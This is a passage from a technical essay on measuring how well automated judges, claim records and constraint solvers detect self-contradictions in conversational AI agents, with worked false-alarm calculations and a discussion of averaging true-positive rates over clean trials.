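- Line-to-line consistency = (1 / (T − 1)) × the sum, from t = 2 to T, of min J(r_i, r_t) over all i < t

J is the judge's verdict, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. Taking the lowest verdict has the same effect as taking the highest contradiction score in DECODE, except that the verdicts are binary, so there is no threshold to adjust.

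In practice the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the conversation up to a given reply and lists the agent's earlier lines that clearly conflict with that reply. An empty list counts as 1. Checking 30 replies this way takes 29 calls instead of the 435 needed to compare them two at a time, and the conversation shows which question a "Yes" was answering.

To validate the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues asked people to rate excerpts for consistency on a scale from 1 to 6, and counted ratings of 4 or more as "consistent". They report the percentage of cases in which the judge agreed with the raters, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

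| Type of conversation | Agreement between judge and people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 94.3% | 0.47 |
| Student and teacher | 89.8% | 0.71 |
| Patient and therapist | 89.8% | 0.67 |

Open-ended chat has the highest agreement but the lowest kappa, which is typical when one answer is far more common than the other. If both figures come from the same judgements, chance agreement was about 89 per cent, and only about 6 per cent of the verdicts were "inconsistent". A judge that called every line consistent would then also have agreed with people about 94 per cent of the time, without finding any contradictions. The kappa of 0.47 shows that the real judge did better than that, but neither figure gives its true-positive rate.

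Pairs of human raters agreed only 71 to 75 per cent of the time across the same three types of conversation, with low kappas of 0.21 to 0.26, although these figures also cover consistency with the assigned persona. The averages in Abdulhai and colleagues' text differ from those in their tables. The average kappa is 0.40 for the judge and 0.06 for people in the text, but 0.55 and 0.30 in the tables. The judge scores higher in both, but the human ratings used for the comparison are not very reliable.

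### How false alarms add up

The earlier calculation for 15 agent turns works for a conversation of any length. A conversation with n agent statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of consistent pairs, its errors are independent, and one flagged pair is enough to flag the conversation, then it flags a share 1 − (1 − f)^(n(n − 1)/2) of clean conversations.

| Statements by the agent | Pairs | Clean conversations flagged if f = 0.1% | Clean conversations flagged if f = 1% |
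|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4% | 36% |
| 15 | 105 | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 435 | 35% | 99% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The detector in the invented test flagged 10 per cent of the clean conversations. If each conversation had 30 statements and the detector compared every pair, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.024 per cent of pairs, or roughly one in 4,100, to achieve that result. The best model on Dialogue NLI mislabelled about 8 per cent of pairs, although not all of those errors were false contradictions.

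Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, used GPT-4o to compare pairwise checking with checking a whole set at once. Each set contained questions with answers, such as "What colour is the desk?" with "brown" and "Is the desk pink?" with "yes". Every inconsistent set contained two answers that conflicted directly, so a perfect pairwise check would have found them all. Results were scored by macro-F1, which averages F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over the consistent and inconsistent sets. GPT-4o scored 0.57 when it compared the answers pair by pair and 0.93 when it read each set as a whole. Calling every set inconsistent would have scored 0.42, and Song and colleagues note that the pairwise method was heavily biased towards that answer.

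The calculation assumes that false flags on different pairs are independent, but a detector that takes a sarcastic remark literally may flag it against several other statements in the same conversation. With 30 statements and a rate of 0.1 per cent per pair, a clean conversation receives 0.435 false flags on average, whether or not they are independent. If false flags always came in groups of five, only about 8 per cent of clean conversations would contain any, compared with 35 per cent under independence. The per-pair rate therefore can't replace a direct measurement on whole clean conversations.

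### What the remedies cost

Raising the threshold, so that the detector flags only pairs with a very high contradiction score, removes false alarms but also real contradictions with middling scores. It also requires scores that vary, and a judge's stated confidence may hardly vary. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that checks new documents for conflicts with those already in a collection. Its judge, the older and fairly small model GPT-4o mini, gave a confidence with each verdict, and the system accepted conflict verdicts with a confidence above 0.40. On two standard sets of sentence pairs, every conflict verdict had a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, so the threshold never changed a result.

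An evaluator could instead flag a conversation only when the detector flags at least two pairs. With 30 statements and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per pair, this rule would cut the share of clean conversations flagged from 35 to 7 per cent. But the rule would usually miss a conversation like the ferry one, in which only one pair conflicts.

Stricter instructions are not a reliable substitute. Zahweh and colleagues wrote a second prompt that told the judge to report a conflict only when two statements concerned the same entity, time period and attribute and gave mutually exclusive values. In one of the two sets, the judge still flagged 49 per cent of the neutral pairs. With the original prompt, 19 of its 20 false alarms in that set were also neutral pairs. This is a problem for dialogue, where most pairs of statements are neutral because they concern different things.

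#### Topic filters

A topic filter removes many neutral pairs before they reach the detector. It usually converts each statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, calculates how similar the two lists in each pair are, and discards pairs whose similarity is below a cut-off. If a filter left 40 of the 435 pairs in a 30-statement conversation, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 33 per cent of clean conversations instead of 99 per cent. The gain in practice may be smaller, because the remaining pairs are on similar topics and are easier to mistake for contradictions.

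The loss in recall depends on how similar the wording of contradictory statements is. Zahweh and colleagues measured it on 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages:

- 84.2 per cent of the contradictions passed the filter.
- The judge alone detected 67.4 per cent.
- The filter and judge together would detect 59.5 per cent.

The filter therefore lowered recall by about eight percentage points. In another test, where the conflicting documents were edited copies of each other, it missed only one of 211 conflicts. Contradictions in conversation are probably more like the Wikipedia passages, since agents seldom repeat a sentence with one word changed. For example, an agent that says "I have never left Canada" and later "The food in Lisbon was wonderful" has contradicted itself, but the two sentences share almost no words.

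Studies of other documents disagree about where to put the cut-off. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of legal claims, sampled pairs from each band of similarity, had a judge look for contradictions, and concluded that the most similar pairs contained the large majority. *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions inside privacy policies, found that raising the cut-off above 0.5 lost many confirmed contradictions. In one of its two collections, raising the cut-off increased the share of judged pairs that were contradictory from 11.9 to 19.5 per cent, but most contradictions had lower similarity because most of the judged pairs did. An evaluator who wants to filter dialogue pairs should sample them as *CaseFacts* did and check some that the filter would discard.

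#### A second check

Another remedy is to use a permissive first detector and then recheck each pair it flags. *CLASH* (2026), a system for finding contradictions in policy documents, uses GPT-5 mini for the first stage. This stage found 92 to 100 per cent of the contradictions, but only 9 to 36 per cent of its flags were correct. The second stage gives a model each flagged clause with the five clauses before and after it, because policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next. In a conversation, the surrounding turns would similarly show what a short answer referred to or whether the agent had openly revised its claim.

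Suppose the first check flags 1 per cent of consistent pairs and the second wrongly confirms one in twenty of those flags. Together they wrongly flag 0.05 per cent of consistent pairs, and the share of 30-statement conversations flagged despite having no contradictions falls from 99 to 20 per cent. If each check detects 90 per cent of the real contradictions it is given, and their misses are independent, together they find 81 per cent. The second check can lower recall but not raise it, because it is applied only to pairs the first one flagged. It also removes fewer false alarms if both checks use the same model and make the same mistakes.

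Combining two scores can avoid some of this loss. *LegalWiz* (2025) reports that an NLI model alone found 81.6 per cent of self-contradictions in legal documents, with a precision of 37.3 per cent. A weighted combination of its verdicts and a judge's reached an F1 of 89.5 per cent. That F1 requires a recall of at least 81 per cent even with perfect precision, so the combination removed most of the false alarms with almost no loss of recall. However, the test had only 100 pairs of this type, and they came from legal documents rather than conversations.

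### What no pair can show

All these remedies keep Welleck and colleagues' original assumption that every contradiction is between two statements. The three statements about ferry fares (dogs travel free, an adult pays 40 euros, an adult with a dog pays 55 euros) are a counterexample, because they conflict only when all three are taken together.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a large set of statements can be contradictory even when every smaller group within it is consistent. Suppose a ferry has three kennels and an agent says, for each pair of four dogs, that the two are in different kennels. Any five of these six statements can be true together, but all six would require a fourth kennel. Checking every group of up to five statements would therefore miss the contradiction.

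Checking larger groups also produces more false alarms. Thirty statements form 4,060 groups of three, compared with 435 pairs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per group, and again assuming independent errors, a detector that checks every group of three would flag 98 per cent of clean conversations.

Such contradictions also arise when an agent talks about its own life. In one of Kim and colleagues' interviews with persona agents, the agent gave its spouse's full name as it appeared on their marriage certificate and said that this person had died on 26 October 2004. Later it said the marriage date on the certificate was 27 June 2018.

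Any two of the statements are compatible, but all three together imply that the agent married someone who had been dead for almost 14 years. The name is compatible with the death, since spouses die, and with the marriage date. The death and the marriage date are compatible because, without the first statement, the person who died need not be the person the agent married in 2018. To find the contradiction, a reader also has to assume that the agent means the same marriage certificate both times.

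Kim and colleagues use this case to criticise pairwise checks, including the one by Abdulhai and colleagues. The criticism clearly applies to the line-to-line formula. It applies less obviously to the judge, which receives all the agent's earlier lines. But the judge is instructed to list individual earlier lines that conflict with the new one. No single line conflicts with the marriage date, so a judge that followed its instructions literally would return an empty list.

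## Judging a reply against the whole conversation

Any two of the persona's statements about its marriage are consistent with each other, so a detector has to consider several at once to find the contradiction. It can either reread the whole conversation for every new reply or keep a record of what the agent has asserted and update it after each turn.

### What a judge reads and returns

A judge needs the conversation, the reply to examine and a definition of contradiction. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a prompt with five parts:

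- the conversation so far, with numbered turns and a label for each speaker
- a question asking whether the next reply is a self-contradiction
- the reply itself
- a definition of self-contradiction
- an instruction to write out the reasoning first and then answer yes or no

Their definition covers conflicts with the speaker's earlier statements, conflicts within a single reply, and statements that are extremely implausible given what the speaker has already said. It excludes factual errors and disagreements with the other speaker. It doesn't mention corrections, so the judge must decide whether "I was wrong about the cabins" is a contradiction. Adding a sentence about corrections to the prompt could settle this.

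At first, Finch and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label all the chatbot's turns in a conversation at once, but it often focused on only some of them. They switched to giving it one reply to label per prompt, along with the conversation before it. They noticed the problem while testing prompts on a few training conversations and gave no figures for it.

Judging one reply at a time has other advantages. The judge isn't given later turns, so it can't mark a reply as contradictory because of a conflict that arises only afterwards. This fits the convention of counting the later of two conflicting turns as the contradiction. Each reply also gets its own verdict, so an evaluator will notice a missing verdict.

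The drawback is that the judge rereads the history for every reply. If a conversation has 30 exchanges of 100 words each, checking it in a single prompt takes 3,000 words of input, while checking each reply in its own prompt takes 46,500 (100 × (1 + 2 + ... + 30)).

A judge can return more than a yes or no. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, also trained models to explain which utterances conflict and why, so a reader can check the verdict. The judges in *RankJudge* compare two conversations. They write an analysis, give the number of the worst round, choose one of seven types of flaw and name the better conversation. The prompt states that the worse conversation contains exactly one problematic reply. This makes the answers easy to score, but the judges never have to decide whether there is a flaw at all, which is the main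 question in an evaluation where most conversations are clean.

### How well judges have done

Finch and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 1,634 real chatbot replies from 108 of the conversations collected for *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. They compared it with a detector trained on DECODE, the dataset of contradictions written by crowd workers. Human annotators labeled the replies in two rounds, and each detector's score is the average of its scores against the two sets of labels.

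| | Replies flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 250 | 14.6% | 35.9% | 20.7% | 83.0% |
| DECODE detector | 215 | 22.8% | 49.1% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
| One human round against the other | 101 | – | – | 44.3% | 93.1% |

The accuracy figures are misleading because the annotators marked only about 6 per cent of replies as self-contradictions. A detector that flagged nothing would have been about 94 per cent accurate, more accurate than either of the two detectors.

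The human annotators did not agree well either. Their F1 and accuracy imply that both rounds marked about 45 replies, and that only one round marked about 112 others. Another careful reader would presumably also get an F1 of about 44 per cent, so 44 is a more realistic target for a detector than 100.

The test was also slightly unfair to the DECODE detector. One of the four chatbots had already used it to choose among candidate replies, so the contradictions left in that bot's replies were more likely to be ones the detector had missed.

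To see where ChatGPT went wrong, Finch and colleagues studied 40 of its disagreements with people for each of nine behaviours, including self-contradiction. In 14 per cent of these cases it had overlooked something earlier in the conversation, and in 4 per cent it had attributed a statement to the wrong speaker. In one conversation, ChatGPT found no contradiction when a bot said it had not heard of the singer Doja Cat and then called her album amazing. Finch and colleagues suggested comparing a reply with each earlier part of the conversation separately, but this would have the same limits as checking pairs.

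Wen and colleagues tested detectors that give one verdict on each whole dialogue. The dialogues were short, averaging 47 words. Without extra training, Llama 3 8B flagged 96 per cent of the contradictory dialogues, but also more than 90 per cent of the clean ones. After training on similar dialogues, it was 97 per cent accurate. However, ChatGPT had written the contradictory dialogues, while the clean ones came from two existing collections, so the trained model could have scored well by recognising ChatGPT's style.

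More recent models do much better. Lewis and colleagues tested several judges on 500 dialogues from a collection of model-generated contradictions, half of them contradictory. GPT-5 found 86.8 per cent of the contradictions with a precision of 91.6 per cent, which means it flagged 20 of the 250 clean dialogues, or 8 per cent. In the 2023 test, ChatGPT had found 36 per cent of the contradictions and flagged 14 per cent of clean replies. The model may not account for all of this improvement, because people often disagreed about the contradictions in the 2023 test. Small models can still fail badly. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 94 per cent of the contradictory dialogues in the set of 500, but also 88 per cent of the clean ones.

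*TWIST* (2026) tests whether a model can detect that a draft contradicts an earlier conversation. Given the full transcript, Claude flagged about 95 per cent of the contradicting drafts and passed 92 per cent of the "hard negatives", drafts that look contradictory but are not. Gemini's results were similar. GPT-4o, a much older model, passed only 37 per cent of the hard negatives.

The benchmark also varied how much of the conversation the models could read. Given only the relevant excerpts, all three models detected every contradiction, but Claude passed just 50 per cent of the hard negatives. It evidently needed the surrounding turns to recognise that some apparent conflicts were harmless. An automatic search for excerpts may also miss the relevant ones. Gemini's recall was 76 per cent with a simple search of this kind.

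With no access to the conversation, GPT-4o still flagged 71 per cent of the contradicting drafts, compared with 10 to 15 per cent of the other drafts. Claude flagged 34 per cent of the contradicting drafts and Gemini 3 per cent. The drafts must therefore contain clues unrelated to the earlier conversation, and some of GPT-4o's success with the transcript may come from these clues. Running a judge once without the history is an easy way to check any test for this problem.

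### Keeping a record

A detector can keep a record of earlier claims, like the commitment store of dialogue theory. For every reply, it extracts the claims, compares them with the commitments that still stand and updates the record. The record shows which earlier claim the detector compared with the new one.

Suppose the traveller talks to the ferry agent about another trip, out on Friday's night boat and back on Sunday's day boat. The agent replies five times.

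| Reply | What the agent asserts | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check-in closes 45 minutes before departure. On the night boat, dogs may sleep in the cabins. | Add A (check-in, 45 minutes) and B (night boat, dogs in cabins) | Nothing to compare yet |
| 2 | On the day boat, dogs have to stay in the kennels. | Add C (day boat, dogs in kennels) | No conflict, because B is about the other boat |
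| 3 | It was wrong about check-in, which closes 60 minutes before departure. | Withdraw A and add D (check-in, 60 minutes) | Revision |
| 4 | "Yes", when she asks whether he can sleep next to her on Friday. | Add E (Friday's night boat, her dog in her cabin) | Agrees with B |
| 5 | Check-in closes 45 minutes before departure. | Add F (check-in, 45 minutes) and mark the conflict with D | Contradiction |

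A detector that compares claims but ignores acknowledgements would flag reply 3 because 60 minutes conflicts with 45. It would also flag reply 2 if it overlooked the difference between the boats. Of its three flags, only the one on reply 5 would be correct. Reply 5 repeats what the agent said in reply 1, and it is a contradiction only because the agent had since withdrawn that figure.

The example also shows where errors can enter a record:

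- Extraction: the program that writes the record may leave out a claim or distort it.
- Reference: it may not realise that "he" in the traveller's question is the dog.
- Scope: it may drop the words "on the day boat" and record a rule about all boats.
- Time: it may turn permission for Friday into permission for every night.
- Revision: it may miss the agent's admission that it was wrong, or treat an unacknowledged change as a correction.

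An evaluator also has to decide how to count conflicts that follow the first contradiction. The agent has withdrawn neither D nor F, so any further mention of the check-in time will conflict with one of them. If the agent repeats "45 minutes" in four more replies, the evaluator could count five contradictions or one. Either is defensible, but the evaluator should choose before looking at the results.

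Records built for other purposes often handle changes differently. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses a prompt that has a model replace a memory entry when new information "contradicts or updates" it. This suits an assistant that only needs the user's latest preferences. But a detector that did the same with an agent's claims would replace 60 minutes with 45 at reply 5 and report no contradiction.

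Ma and colleagues' fact ledger for interactive stories marks outdated facts as negated. These facts stay in the ledger so that a reader can trace the changes, but later checks ignore them. A door can therefore be locked in one scene and open in the next, provided the narrator has explained how it was opened. The auditor has to decide whether a new statement describes a change in the story or conflicts with it.

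Promises need a further rule. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) notes that a promise gives its recipient the power to release the one who made it. The ferry agent can withdraw its claim about check-in without anyone's permission. But if it has promised to reserve a cabin, saying "I won't reserve it after all" announces a change of plan but does not cancel the promise. The record should keep that commitment until the traveller releases the agent from it.

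### VISTA: carrying claims forward

Lewis and colleagues designed VISTA for assistants that answer from a reference document. It processes each reply in four steps:

1. Split the reply into standalone claims. A language model replaces pronouns with names and includes anything the reply takes for granted.
2. Verify each claim. The model labels it "verified" if the reference document or the claims carried forward from earlier turns support it, and "unverifiable" if they do not.
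3. Classify each unverifiable claim as contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (such as an opinion or a personal experience) or an abstention (such as "I don't know").
4. Carry the verified and out-of-scope claims forward to the next turn, and drop the rest.

In one example, a speaker says that Elvis Presley was called the king of rock and roll, and repeats this later, when the reference document is about Michael Jackson. The repeated claim can be confirmed from the record of the conversation but not from that document.

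VISTA's record keeps only the agent's claims that were verified or out of scope, so it omits some of what the agent has asserted. If the ferry company's documents did not mention dogs, the agent's claim about cabins would count as lacking evidence and VISTA would drop it, leaving nothing in the record for the later claim about kennels to contradict. Similarly, an agent that first contradicts the document and then gives the correct answer without acknowledging the change has contradicted itself, but VISTA has already discarded the first answer.

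The model can also misclassify claims, because the examples in the prompt teach it to treat opinions and personal experiences as out of scope. If an agent says it loves jazz and later says it hates jazz, the model may label the second claim out of scope instead of contradicted, and then carry both claims forward. Revisions are also a problem because none of the four steps removes an old claim from the record.

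In the default version, the model reads the conversation when it splits a reply into claims but not when it verifies or classifies them. Lewis and colleagues tested this version on the 500 dialogues described above, then again with the full conversation added to the verification and classification prompts. Each arrow in the table goes from the default result to the result with the added history. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

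| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 of a plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% → 61% | 1% → 7% | 34.6 → 72.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62% → 83% | 9% → 19% | 72.7 → 82.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | 15% → 86% | 7% → 14% | 24.9 → 86.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53% → 78% | 22% → 30% | 60.6 → 74.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | under 1% → 31% | under 1% → 15% | 1.6 → 42.7 | 67.0 |

Adding the history greatly improved F1, mainly by raising recall. Lewis and colleagues give an example that the default version misses, in which an assistant says that its brother lives out of town and later that its brother lives in the city. The two claims are compatible in isolation, since the assistant could have two brothers, but in the conversation it is clearly talking about the same one. Missing this contradiction is an error of reference, because splitting the reply into claims removed the information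 that identified the brother.

Lewis and colleagues also report little loss of precision. It fell by five or six points for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o and rose for the other three models. But the share of clean dialogues flagged rose for all five, and roughly doubled for GPT-4o and GPT-5. This increase is hard to see in the precision figures because half the dialogues were contradictory, so the extra correct flags outnumbered the extra false ones. If most conversations were clean, the extra false flags could outnumber the extra correct ones.

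The record helped weaker models most. When Lewis and colleagues removed the carried-forward claims but kept the full history, F1 fell by about 23 points for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, by five or six for GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, and by only one for GPT-5. GPT-5 did best as a plain judge, with no record and no separate steps. For a strong model, a record like VISTA's is therefore useful more because people can inspect its claims than because it improves accuracy.

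A separate human check gives reason for caution about VISTA's contradiction labels. Lewis and colleagues sampled 140 conversations, deliberately including 20 in which VISTA, running on DeepSeek-V3, had predicted a contradiction. Annotators labelled 888 claims across the sample and found that only eight were contradicted. They therefore confirmed a contradiction in at most eight of the 20 conversations, or 40 per cent. VISTA could have been right more often than that if some of its predictions concerned turns the annotators did not label.

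### SKG-Eval: rules on a graph of claims

VISTA uses a language model at every step, while Shil and Samui's SKG-Eval uses one only to extract claims and relies on fixed rules for the other steps. The model turns each reply into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism). It also labels each relation as additive if several values can be true together, as with a person's hobbies, or exclusive if only one can, as with a person's birthplace.

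The triples form a graph in which subjects and objects are points and relations are the lines between them. If a new subject closely resembles an old one, the program merges them. It then compares each new claim with the earlier claims attached to the same point, measuring the similarity of relations and objects as a topic filter does. The main rules run in this order:

1. Negation: one relation contains a word such as "not", "never" or "cannot", the other does not, and their objects are similar. The confidence is 0.95.
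2. Opposites: the two relations are listed as antonyms, such as "increases" and "decreases". The confidence is 0.88.
3. Numbers: the relations are similar but the numbers differ. The confidence is 0.92.
4. Exclusive values: both relations are exclusive and nearly the same, but their objects differ. The confidence increases with the difference between the objects.
5. Drift: the relations are fairly similar and the objects are only partly similar. The confidence depends on how similar the objects are.

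The first rule that applies to a pair sets the confidence. Before applying the number rule, the program also discards pairs it should not compare, such as a statement of fact and a piece of advice. The reply's logic score is one minus the highest confidence found. If an agent says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later says it has no effect on metabolic rate, the negation rule gives a confidence of 0.95, so the logic score is 0.05.

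Shil and Samui found that most failures began with extraction, especially when the model broke a claim into incomplete pieces or failed to identify what a name referred to. Merging creates more errors about what names refer to. If the program merged "adult ticket" with "child ticket" because the phrases are similar, their different prices would look like a contradiction.

The extraction instructions also cause scope errors because they remove descriptions of location from subjects. "Cabins on the lower deck allow dogs" and "Cabins on the upper deck do not allow dogs" could become opposite claims about cabins in general. The number rule compares numerals without converting units, so it could flag "the crossing takes 9 hours" and "the crossing takes 540 minutes" as a contradiction. The graph stores the turn in which the agent made a claim but has no field for when the claim applies, so a 9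 o'clock departure on Fridays could appear to conflict with a 10 o'clock departure on Sundays.

SKG-Eval looks for revisions by searching the user's message for words such as "change", "replace" and "instead", and so it leaves the old coffee slogan out of the comparison.

But the rule doesn't check the agent's own replies for corrections. In the check-in example, the traveller did not ask for a change, so the number rule would probably flag the agent's honest correction from 45 to 60 minutes. Marker words can also mislead, since a question like "Is there a fee to change my booking?" contains one but doesn't revise anything.

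It is also unclear how long a revision lasts. The main description of the method says that leaving out the old claim is temporary and does not alter the graph, but an appendix says the program marks the old claim as deprecated. If the effect lasts only one turn, the agent's next mention of the new slogan could conflict with the old one.

In tests on six hand-built sessions, SKG-Eval had an average F1 of 79.8 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for GPT-4o reading the full history. This is weak evidence that the rules find contradictions better than a judge, because Shil and Samui designed the sessions to trigger particular rules and asked GPT-4o only for an overall quality rating from 1 to 5. In one session, they also counted "I wash dirty dishes" followed by "I sweep the kitchen floor" as a failure, although both can be true.

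SKG-Eval has a clearer advantage in cost. Scoring 1,000 turns cost $0.71, compared with $27.10 for the GPT-4o judge. Its rules also return the same scores every time when given the same extracted claims. Each flag lists the two claims and the rule that triggered it.

### Treating a dialogue as a set of constraints

VISTA and SKG-Eval both check one new claim at a time. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) checks all the relevant values in a dialogue together. TODs are task-oriented dialogues, in which an assistant helps someone with a task such as finding a restaurant.

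In their example, a database contains two Spanish restaurants and a Lebanese one called Beirut. The assistant says there are three Spanish restaurants. The user asks for a cheap one, and the assistant recommends Beirut. The number three conflicts with the database, and the recommendation conflicts with the user's request.

The method first turns every value or count in the dialogue into a variable, such as the type of food or the number of restaurants. It then applies six patterns of constraint:

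- A value must be of the right type, so a location cannot be "Indian".
- Mentions that refer to the same value must match throughout the dialogue.
- Alternatives listed in one utterance must differ from each other.
- If the dialogue says that no restaurant fits a description, the database must contain none.
- If it says that some restaurant fits, the database must contain at least one.
- If it gives a number, the database must contain exactly that many.

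A program called a constraint solver finds the combinations of values that satisfy all the constraints. If the dialogue's values are not among them, the dialogue is inconsistent. The solver also finds the closest valid combination, which shows what to change. In the example, "three" should be "two", "Lebanese" should be "Spanish" and "Beirut" should be "Taberna", the cheap Spanish restaurant.

Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 dialogue-database pairs. They made half of the dialogues inconsistent with their databases by changing values at random.

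| Source of the variables | How the method checks them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing annotations | Whole dialogue together | 91.6% |
| Existing annotations | Each turn separately | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | Whole dialogue together | 75.9% |

The fall to 79 per cent comes from ignoring the links between turns. For example, a Lebanese restaurant looks like a good recommendation in isolation, but it is wrong because the user had earlier asked for Spanish food.

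The fall to 75.9 per cent has a different cause. This fully automatic version checks the whole dialogue, but GPT-4o has to find the variables. If it misses a value or labels it wrongly, the solver works with missing or incorrect constraints. Labruna and colleagues attribute most of the errors to this step. The method was right about 99 of 108 dialogues with existing annotations and 82 with GPT-4o's, so extraction added a net 17 errors to the nine that remained with existing annotations. Checking turns separately gave about 85 correct answers, too close to 82 to show which problem is more serious.

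Even the 91.6 per cent may be slightly too high, because Labruna and colleagues used the solver they were testing, along with manual inspection, to find and remove dialogues with annotation errors before the test. The result also provides little evidence about self-contradiction, because the altered values conflicted with the database and not necessarily with anything the assistant had said before.

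The approach is still valuable for contradictions that no pair can reveal. One example is the agent that says of every two of the four dogs that they are in different kennels, when the ferry has only three kennels. A solver would have one variable for each dog, three possible values for each variable, and six constraints, each requiring two dogs to have different values. It would detect the contradiction by finding that no combination of values meets all the constraints. The ferry fares would need a new pattern, because none of the six existing patterns can add the price of an adult ticket to the price for a dog.

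None of the six patterns represents a revision either. When the ferry agent corrects the check-in time, the extraction step would have to recognise the correction and remove the constraint that sets the time at 45 minutes. Otherwise the solver would have to satisfy both times, and it would report the correction as a contradiction.

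## True-positive rates that are zero by construction

An evaluator may compute a detector's true-positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), for each conversation and then average the results. In a conversation with no contradiction, TP and FN are both zero, so the rate is 0/0.

A detector that misses five out of five contradictions has a true-positive rate of 0/5, which is 0. When a conversation contains no contradictions, the rate is 0/0, which has no definite value because every number multiplied by zero gives zero. Every detector, good or bad, gets 0/0 on such a conversation.

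*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) accordingly lists the true-positive rate as undefined for any test set without positive cases, and specificity as undefined for any set without negative cases. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) encountered the second case in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, where they asked eight language models to find errors in 237 written physics solutions, 107 of which contained an error. For subsets containing only faulty solutions, they reported recall but not specificity, because there were no error-free solutions to flag by mistake.

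### What to enter for a clean trial

In the invented test of 200 conversations, the detector's true-positive rate is 1 for eight of them, 0 for two and undefined for the other 190. The average depends almost entirely on how the evaluator treats those 190.

| Value for each clean trial | This detector | A perfect detector | A detector that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/200 = 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |
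| 1 | 198/200 = 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 if not flagged, 0 if flagged | 179/200 = 0.895 | 1 | 0.95 |
| None (trial left out) | 8/10 = 0.80 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row gives the true-positive rate. Entering 0 makes a detector that catches four in five contradictions look almost useless, although 0 may seem the cautious choice. Entering 1 makes the same detector look almost perfect and gives a score of 0.95 to a detector that does nothing.

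The third rule at least uses the clean trials. Here it gives the detector's accuracy, the share of all trials classified correctly. But the detector that never flags anything has higher accuracy than the one that finds eight of the ten contradictions.

Something similar happened at TREC, an evaluation series for search systems, in a test of programs that push relevant tweets to a user's phone. Some topics had days with no relevant tweets, called "silent days". On a silent day, the official 2015 score gave a program 1 for sending nothing and 0 for sending anything. *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2016) reports that an "empty run", which never sent a tweet, scored 0.2471 under this rule and beat most of the real programs. An empty run earns points only on silent days, so about a quarter of the scores must have come from such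 days.

Tan and colleagues compared this with a rule that gives every program 0 on a silent day, whatever it does. They found no discernible relationship between the scores under the two rules. They think either rule can be defended. Rewarding silence favours programs that avoid disturbing the user unnecessarily, but a user who receives nothing can't tell whether there was anything to send. For 2016, TREC decided to report both versions and rank programs by the one that rewards silence.

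Without the clean trials, the true-positive rate of 0.80 is based on only ten trials. But scoring the 190 clean trials as zeros adds no evidence about how well the detector finds contradictions, because they contain none. They are still useful for the false-positive rate, which is 19/190 in this test.

### Why the average has a ceiling

The ceiling of 0.05 in the table equals the prevalence, and this holds for any test. Suppose K of N trials contain a contradiction, so that the prevalence is π = K/N. Let R be the detector's average true-positive rate over those K trials, and let c be the value that the evaluator enters for each of the other N − K trials:

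- Reported average = (K × R + (N − K) × c) / N = πR + (1 − π)c

With c = 0, the average is πR, which is at most π because R is at most 1. With c = 1, the average is 1 − π(1 − R), which is at least 1 − π. Under either rule, a perfect detector scores only π higher than a useless one, or 0.05 higher in the invented test.

If several detectors process the same conversations, π is the same for all of them, so the zeros do not change their ranking. Detectors with true-positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60 would score 0.04 and 0.03, which is a smaller difference but the same order.

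The order can reverse when the conversations come from different agents. Suppose a team runs one detector on 100 conversations with each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a contradiction | 20 | 2 |
| Contradictory trials that the detector flags | 10 | 2 |
| True-positive rate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average with 0 for clean trials | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With zeros entered, the detector seems to work five times as well on agent A as on agent B, although it missed half of A's contradictions and none of B's. The average mostly reflects how often the agents contradicted themselves. B did so only twice, so catching both is weak evidence that the detector would catch every contradiction by B.

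Entering 1 happens to rank these two agents correctly, with 0.90 for A and 1.00 for B. It fails for a third agent that has two contradictory trials. The detector misses both, but the agent's average would still be 0.98, well above A's.

The same effect can make an unchanged detector appear to get worse as the agent improves. If developers reduce the number of trials in which an agent contradicts itself from 20 out of 100 to 2, and the detector still catches half of them, the zero-filled average falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

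The figure of 0.04 is the share of all conversations in which the detector catches a real contradiction. A company with 10,000 similar conversations a day could expect the detector to catch contradictions in about 400 of them and miss contradictions in about 100. This helps in planning how many cases staff will have to handle. Evaluators should call the figure something like "caught contradictions per trial", because readers who see "true-positive rate" will assume that the detector missed 96 per cent of the contradictions.

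### Several contradictions in one conversation

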